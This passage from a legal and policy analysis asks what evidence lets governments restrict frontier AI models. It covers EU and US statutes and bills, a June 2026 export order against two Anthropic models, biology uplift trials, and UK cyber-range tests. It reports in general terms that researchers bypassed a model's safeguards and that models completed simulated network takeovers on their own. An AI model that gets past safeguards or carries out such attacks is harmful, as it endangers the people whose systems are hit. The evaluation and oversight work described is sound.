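The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model comes next in the same list, but it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", not that there be serious and substantiated concern. Read literally, Article 93 requires more evidence for a safety fix than for taking the product off the market. A court would probably not accept that, because withdrawal is the greater intrusion and the Commission would have to explain why a fix wouldn't work as well. The wording may still be useful if a developer refuses to supply any documentation and the Commission wants to withdraw its model without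 having been able to establish how dangerous it is.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. There is apparently no published decision using them against a model, and therefore no official interpretation of "serious and substantiated".

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The harm has to come from a single incident caused by the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or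 user.

The risk only has to be foreseeable, so a developer can't dismiss it just because no such disaster has happened. "Material" is harder to apply. If a developer thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is ten. The statute sets no probability threshold for deciding whether that risk is material.

The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. This is a simple version of the baseline scientists use to test whether a model gives people any extra ability. But the other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can rely on the exclusion if a library book contains the same instructions, but not if only a competitor's chatbot provides them.

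SB 53 doesn't allow California to block a model, however dangerous. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must assess and report. These duties apply to developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Training one would take about 7,500 H100 chips running for a year at a realistic level of use. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California therefore gets information about a model without having to show first that it is dangerous.

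Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to generate the missing evidence by having developers disclose how they manage risks and officials check their claims. That makes a light duty based on size easier to defend, because the duty produces facts a government would need to justify anything harsher.

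New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which Ziosi and colleagues trace to California's SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers then agreed amendments with the governor that dropped the prohibition and replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

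### Federal proposals to stop a model

Congress has passed no comparable law, but two proposals would let the federal government halt a model based on evidence that it is dangerous. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Rep. Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026).

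The bill's ordinary duties depend on size. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors.

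The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this wording, the risk has to be present or impending, but the harm could be further off than "imminent" suggests in everyday English. Suppose tests show that a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, which would take a year. The Secretary could argue that the risk exists today. The developer would answer that this reading makes every catastrophic risk imminent as soon as somebody discovers it, so the word "imminent" would add nothing. A court might have to choose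 between these readings before considering the evidence.

The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the Secretary would have to justify the order at that hearing. The Secretary should therefore lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Only the federal district court in Washington could then review the decision, and its ruling could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

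In June, Rep. Trahan's office released an earlier draft, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which included a cost-benefit test. It defined acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Applying the test would have meant, for example, estimating what a model might contribute to medicine and weighing that against a small chance of an epidemic.

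Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think its threshold for action is too high. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm, yet the government could act only on large events. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Industry objections have focused more on disclosure. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft's audits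 and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and it would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

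The other proposal comes from Anthropic, developer of the Claude models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that under the company's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

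These figures are close to California's, but Anthropic's draft ties them to a power that California lacks. The draft also sets a stricter procedure than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, so it would need its evidence beforehand, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and justify the order later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

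Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents AI laboratories have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government could still use the power, because the draft is about risk rather than past damage. But it would have to use tests and smaller incidents to argue that there is a risk of much larger harm.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. The company had an obvious interest in this protection, because in June the government had sent it a letter forcing it to withdraw its two most advanced models.

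### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

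Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The order restricted access to finished models and gave the government no information about anyone's computing power. But it shows how little evidence an agency may disclose when it acts on a claimed dangerous capability and no AI statute sets a threshold.

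#### Legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

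Neither was an obvious fit. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, so it would have stopped a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff from using the model. According to the Harvard essay, it is also doubtful that a company "exports" a model by letting someone query it, since the user never obtains the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he thought the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed.

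#### The evidence

In the letter, Lutnick asserted an unacceptable risk of the models being used by, or diverted to, foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, in an article republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The two reports are compatible, because an official can state a conclusion without giving the evidence for it.

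David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the result amounted to an operable cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

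Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard is perfect.

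At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify a number of software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

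This comparison addresses the right question, whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, but it comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. It also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have exposed a more dangerous ability on other tasks. The government could have settled both doubts by publishing its own tests.

On 18 June, Obernolte and three other members of Congress, from both parties, asked Lutnick for those tests in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, what factual basis it had for expecting a military-intelligence use, whether other publicly available models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

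In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that when he was asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a telephone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said that none had needed to.

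#### How it ended

On 26 June the department allowed a selected group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew them, telling the company in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

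Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised government testers earlier access to future models. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. If they thought that about the old ones, it is hard to see why the models had to be unavailable for 18 days, but CAISI's reasoning is not public.

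No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

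Even if the case had reached judgment, the court might not have examined the evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 was. Courts generally can't review BIS's reasoning on export controls, so the judge could have ruled only on whether using a model is an export.

### Which powers need evidence of danger

| Power or duty | What triggers it | Evidence that the particular model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
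| EU systemic-risk duties, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent capabilities or impact | None |
| EU qualified alert, Article 90 | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that Article 51 applies | A reasoned suspicion, or none if the alert is about Article 51 |
| EU evaluation, Article 92 | Gaps in the information on compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | Stated reasons, but no proof |
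| EU risk reduction, Article 93 | "Serious and substantiated concern" | An evaluation of the model |
| EU withdrawal, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Not specified, but proportionality applies |
| California reporting, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Enough for the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing |
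| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Enough to persuade a judge beforehand |
| Order of June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary's finding of "unacceptable risk" | Asserted in the letter, with no evidence published |

Size alone is generally enough when a government wants information. Another bill before Congress would extend this approach to testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the risks from systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some of these evaluations would be classified. But the two federal proposals would require evidence of danger to stop a model, and the EU would require it to make risk reduction mandatory.

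The June order would have been hard to defend under those tests. In the EU, the Commission would have needed an evaluation before it could demand better safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that flaws in Fable 5's safeguards could foreseeably lead to a cyber attack causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The department would have lost if the models added nothing to what attackers already had.

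The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a similar order, though. The Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could argue that this is a different ground and use export controls again.

The size-based laws are the better precedent for a regulator who wants cloud providers to identify their customers, because she too would be asking only for information. But those laws impose duties on the model's developer, and none of the AI laws in the table requires a cloud provider to name a customer. She can cite the size-based laws to show that legislatures accept size as a reason to require reporting, but she would still have to explain why a very large training run justifies disclosing who is paying for it.

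## Biology: proving that a model adds to what people can already do

The regulator who wants cloud providers to identify their customers fears that the next big model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Researchers can't test this until they know what "untrained" means, which part of the work the model would help with, and how well the person would do without it. A cloud provider's lawyers will ask the same questions, so she should answer them before collecting studies.

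### From a fear to a testable claim

A test of whether a model adds to what people can already do should start by specifying what kind of person might misuse it. A student who has never worked in a laboratory needs help with almost everything and may fail even with an excellent adviser, while a biologist with a doctorate may need help with only one difficult stage. A model's failure to help the student is therefore only weak evidence that it would fail to help the biologist.

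The task has to be something that people either complete or don't, such as producing a measured quantity of a harmless virus within eight weeks. A goal like "learning how viruses work" is too vague to score.

She also needs a baseline, which is usually internet access without a model. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than at the baseline. A court should care more about uplift than about how well the model answers biology questions, because libraries and search engines already contain a great deal of biology. A model that scores 40% on a virology exam could add more than one that scores 90%, if the first helps people where they get stuck and the second only gives answers they could find online. The choice of baseline can decide the result. If anyone can already download a model that gives good advice, a larger model adds only the difference between the two.

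Finally, she has to say how success at the task would lead to harm, because an uplift test covers only one of the steps involved. The person must want to hurt people, get equipment and materials without anyone stopping them, make something dangerous rather than harmless, and release it.

Her claim might then be that people with almost no laboratory experience who have the best current models and the internet will complete these tasks more often than similar people who have only the internet. To test it, researchers should decide at random who gets the models. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more determined ones might all choose the models, and they would have done better even without them.

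### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Working with Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so they were beginners at laboratory work but not necessarily at biology.

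The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the "core sequence", which stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic code.

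Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting people's chances by three quarters to more than doubling them.

Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. A company would object to relying on the result for those 128, since excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. It would also object that the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. With five independent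 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

In other respects the trial should stand up well to cross-examination. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, and they replaced their planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded, but they made both changes before they knew who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

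### How likely is it that the models helped?

So few people finished the core sequence that comparing four successes with five tells us very little. Hong and colleagues therefore also analyzed all five tasks together, allowing for some participants being better at everything. They estimated that the models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range if the analysis is right.

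Anyone with a calculator can turn this interval into the probabilities a court might want. Ratios like this one usually follow a roughly normal curve once one takes their logarithms. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963, so the middle of the curve is at 0.331. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is

(0.963 + 0.301) / 3.92 = 0.322

A ratio of 1, meaning no uplift, has a logarithm of 0. This is 1.03 standard deviations below the middle of the normal curve, so about 85% of the curve lies above it. A ratio of 2 has a logarithm of 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the middle, so about 13% of the curve lies above it.

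The paper puts the chance of any uplift at 85.5%, so the approximation works well for that figure. The paper gives no figure for the chance of a doubling, so the 13% depends on the approximation. The same method works for the core sequence, for which the researchers estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

| | Chance of any uplift | Chance that success at least doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A typical task | 85.5% | about 13% |
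| The core sequence | 77.8% | about 7% |

The estimate for the core sequence is positive, even though the people with models did slightly worse on it, because the analysis borrows information from the other tasks. A sceptic could reasonably say that this borrowing produced the result. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that successes were rare. Cubing 1.42 because the core sequence has three tasks would be a mistake. It would give almost 2.9, more than twice the researchers' estimate for the sequence.

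### One result under different legal tests

If a regulator only has to show that a claim is more likely than not, the 85.5% probability that mid-2025 models gave novices at least some help with this kind of work is enough. But "some help" includes an improvement too small to matter. Under the same standard, she would fall far short of showing that the models doubled novices' success. *Benzene* would require still more, because the 85.5% is the probability of only one premise in an argument for a significant risk.

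She also loses if the test is statistical significance. The trial's P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a trial of this size would produce a result at least as favourable to them about 76% of the time. Researchers normally want this figure below 5%.

However, the company can't use this to prove that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which by their calculation left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The company can more confidently make the narrower claim that a fivefold uplift from those models is very unlikely, because the upper end of the interval for a typical task is 2.62.

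The government would almost certainly lose if this trial were its main evidence, because *Brown* held that ambiguous proof will not suffice. The registered result weighs slightly against its case, and the more favorable estimate came later. *Turner* and *Pfizer* are more promising because they allow a government to draw a reasonable inference from inconclusive evidence. Even under those cases, the government would need other studies to support the inference that later models will help people more.

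### Tests on paper and on screen

The most impressive results come from tests taken outside the laboratory. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

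Those figures compare a model with an expert, so they don't measure uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices the same test and seven others, with and without models. On the virology questions, novices scored about 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, higher than the experts' score. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

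The paper's abstract describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, not the ratio of accuracy rates. Odds of 1 to 19, which is 5%, become about 4.16 to 19, which is 18%, so the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. If an official told a judge that accuracy had more than quadrupled, the other side could easily refute the claim.

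The study was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten of its 57 participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one long computer task each. The experts whom the novices outscored had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

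One exception in the results is especially useful to lawyers. On a long virology design problem, people with models scored about the same as people without them (0.53 versus 0.58). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The result is shaky because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But if their explanation is right, having the paper helped as much as having a chatbot, and the measured uplift depended on how hard the paper was to find.

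Evidence that models can write good instructions has the same limitation. According to Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. In the same month, two scientists at RAND, an American think-tank, showed that commercial models could assist with a difficult stage of making poliovirus. These findings show that the advice is available. To show uplift, someone would have to give the advice to one group but not another and compare how well they do.

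High scores are more useful for explaining why officials can no longer dismiss the risk. In a commentary from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's organisers points out that companies used to rely on biology tests to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts. The tests could no longer serve that purpose once models did better. A model that fails a test probably can't help people learn the subject, but passing doesn't guarantee that it can.

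#### Safeguards on or off

In the laboratory trial, the models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The models in the computer study did have safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants who were given models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. That figure includes anyone who didn't mention the subject. The participants were also answering exam questions, which are less likely to trigger a filter than a request for help with a weapon.

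Whether to test a model with or without its safeguards depends on what the government wants to regulate. For a chatbot that the public can use only through the developer's website, the test should include the safeguards. But a rule about training runs applies before anyone knows how the developer will release the model. If the developer publishes it for download, users can remove the safeguards, so a test without them is a fair guide to the danger. A computing provider can still reply that its customers don't plan to publish their models.

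### Bad advice or inexperienced hands?

Models helped novices a lot with tasks on a screen but hardly at all in a laboratory. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills people acquire by practice and can't easily learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If the obstacle is a lack of practical skill, a more capable chatbot may not help much, and a forecast based on exam scores will overstate the danger.

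In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. A 2026 model gave the right advice in the case the paper illustrates. The analysis agrees with Hong and colleagues' own observation that participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

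If bad advice was the obstacle, newer models could produce a much larger uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection against it. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be harder. But far fewer people managed the other two core tasks.

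A court should be careful about counting these studies as independent confirmation, because SecureBio was involved in all of them. It developed the virology test, employs several of the people who wrote the computer study, and published both of these articles. SecureBio's involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but an opponent will point it out.

The obvious way to settle the dispute is to repeat the laboratory trial with 2026 models, but apparently nobody has published a completed trial of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, a developer's account published in November 2026, places its new model among the highest-performing models on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. That result measures the model's knowledge rather than what a novice could do with its help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces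 a test in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. These data are closer to real work than the tidy images in scientific papers, but the test still doesn't involve a person carrying out the experiment.

The regulator could commission the missing trial herself. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The number of participants would depend on the size of the uplift she needs to detect, and she should announce that size before the trial starts. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, a trial would need about 90 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a larger effect. It would need about 350 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. A trial also takes time, and developers released new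 models while the first trial was still running.

### What the developers concluded

AI companies have acted on weaker evidence than a court might require. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. OpenAI labels such a model "High" capability in biology and has applied the label as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also say that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

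A precautionary label means the company couldn't exclude the danger. If the regulator presents it to a court as a finding that the danger exists, the company can use its own documents to correct her. The label is still useful under *Pfizer*, because a developer that spends money guarding against a risk will struggle to call the same risk purely hypothetical.

Anthropic's later thresholds separate known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model might help a capable team work faster without enabling it to invent a new kind of weapon. But a threshold judgment like this is the company's own assessment of a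 mixture of tests, so it has no P value that a judge could examine.

That statement is about skilled people, whom the laboratory trial left out. In tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a catastrophic scenario with the model than with the internet alone, although nobody's plan was judged fully workable. There is no comparable evidence about what skilled people can do in a laboratory. METR expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to score. A regulator who is mainly worried about a trained team should therefore not base her case on trials with students, whatever their results.

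### From the laboratory to an outbreak

For ethical reasons, the participants in Active Site's trial never came close to making a weapon. The researchers gave them harmless materials and deliberately kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried a single project from beginning to end. Participants also didn't have to find equipment or buy supplies, which would have made the work harder. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a real attacker might have more time and be able to do both. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

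The best available attempt to connect the trial with actual harm is a survey. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records to estimate the chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, whether deliberately or through a laboratory accident. A major outbreak was one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%.

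They then asked what people would think if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift at the laboratory tasks roughly doubled the estimated risk of an outbreak. It makes sense that the risk rose by less, because most people who can do the tasks don't want to hurt anyone, and some outbreaks wouldn't involve novices or chatbots.

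When the forecasters learned the trial's real results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The regulator can use the survey to argue that a large uplift would matter. But the company can reply that the only completed trial of this size found no such uplift, and that the forecasters she is quoting became slightly less worried when they saw the results.

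## Cyber attack: tests of what models do on their own

In the biology trial, researchers had to estimate how much models could help an attacker from what students managed with harmless materials. Cyber tests need less guesswork because the model itself attacks a working network built for the test. A regulator who feared hacking rather than biological viruses would therefore have better evidence to justify identifying cloud customers, but would still have to connect a simulated break-in with harm to real people.

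### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people can attack safely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has experts fill its ranges with machines, services and security flaws. According to AISI, an AI agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. It continues until it succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

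AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness to find a hidden "flag". Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for evaluating advanced models. A model could solve every puzzle and still be unable to combine the solutions into an attack that takes a skilled person several days.

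Unlike the participants in the biology trial, a model in a range can attempt the whole sequence. If it takes over the network, the testers have seen the ability they were worried about, and they can't attribute the success to a human expert. They can also reset the network and run the test again, which is much easier than recruiting another 153 students.

### The results up to December 2026

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

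Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

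Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the attacker started with access. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Zero Energy has much stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. The model's task is to gain administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the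 range. The fastest run took five hours and the median run about 15.

The last column of the table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each model's underlying success rate, calculated from AISI's counts.

| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
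| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

### Proving that a model can do something

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Mythos Preview's three successes are reasonably compatible with any true success rate between just under 7% and 65%. At the low end of that range, it would have had about a one-in-forty chance of succeeding three or more times, and at the high end, about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

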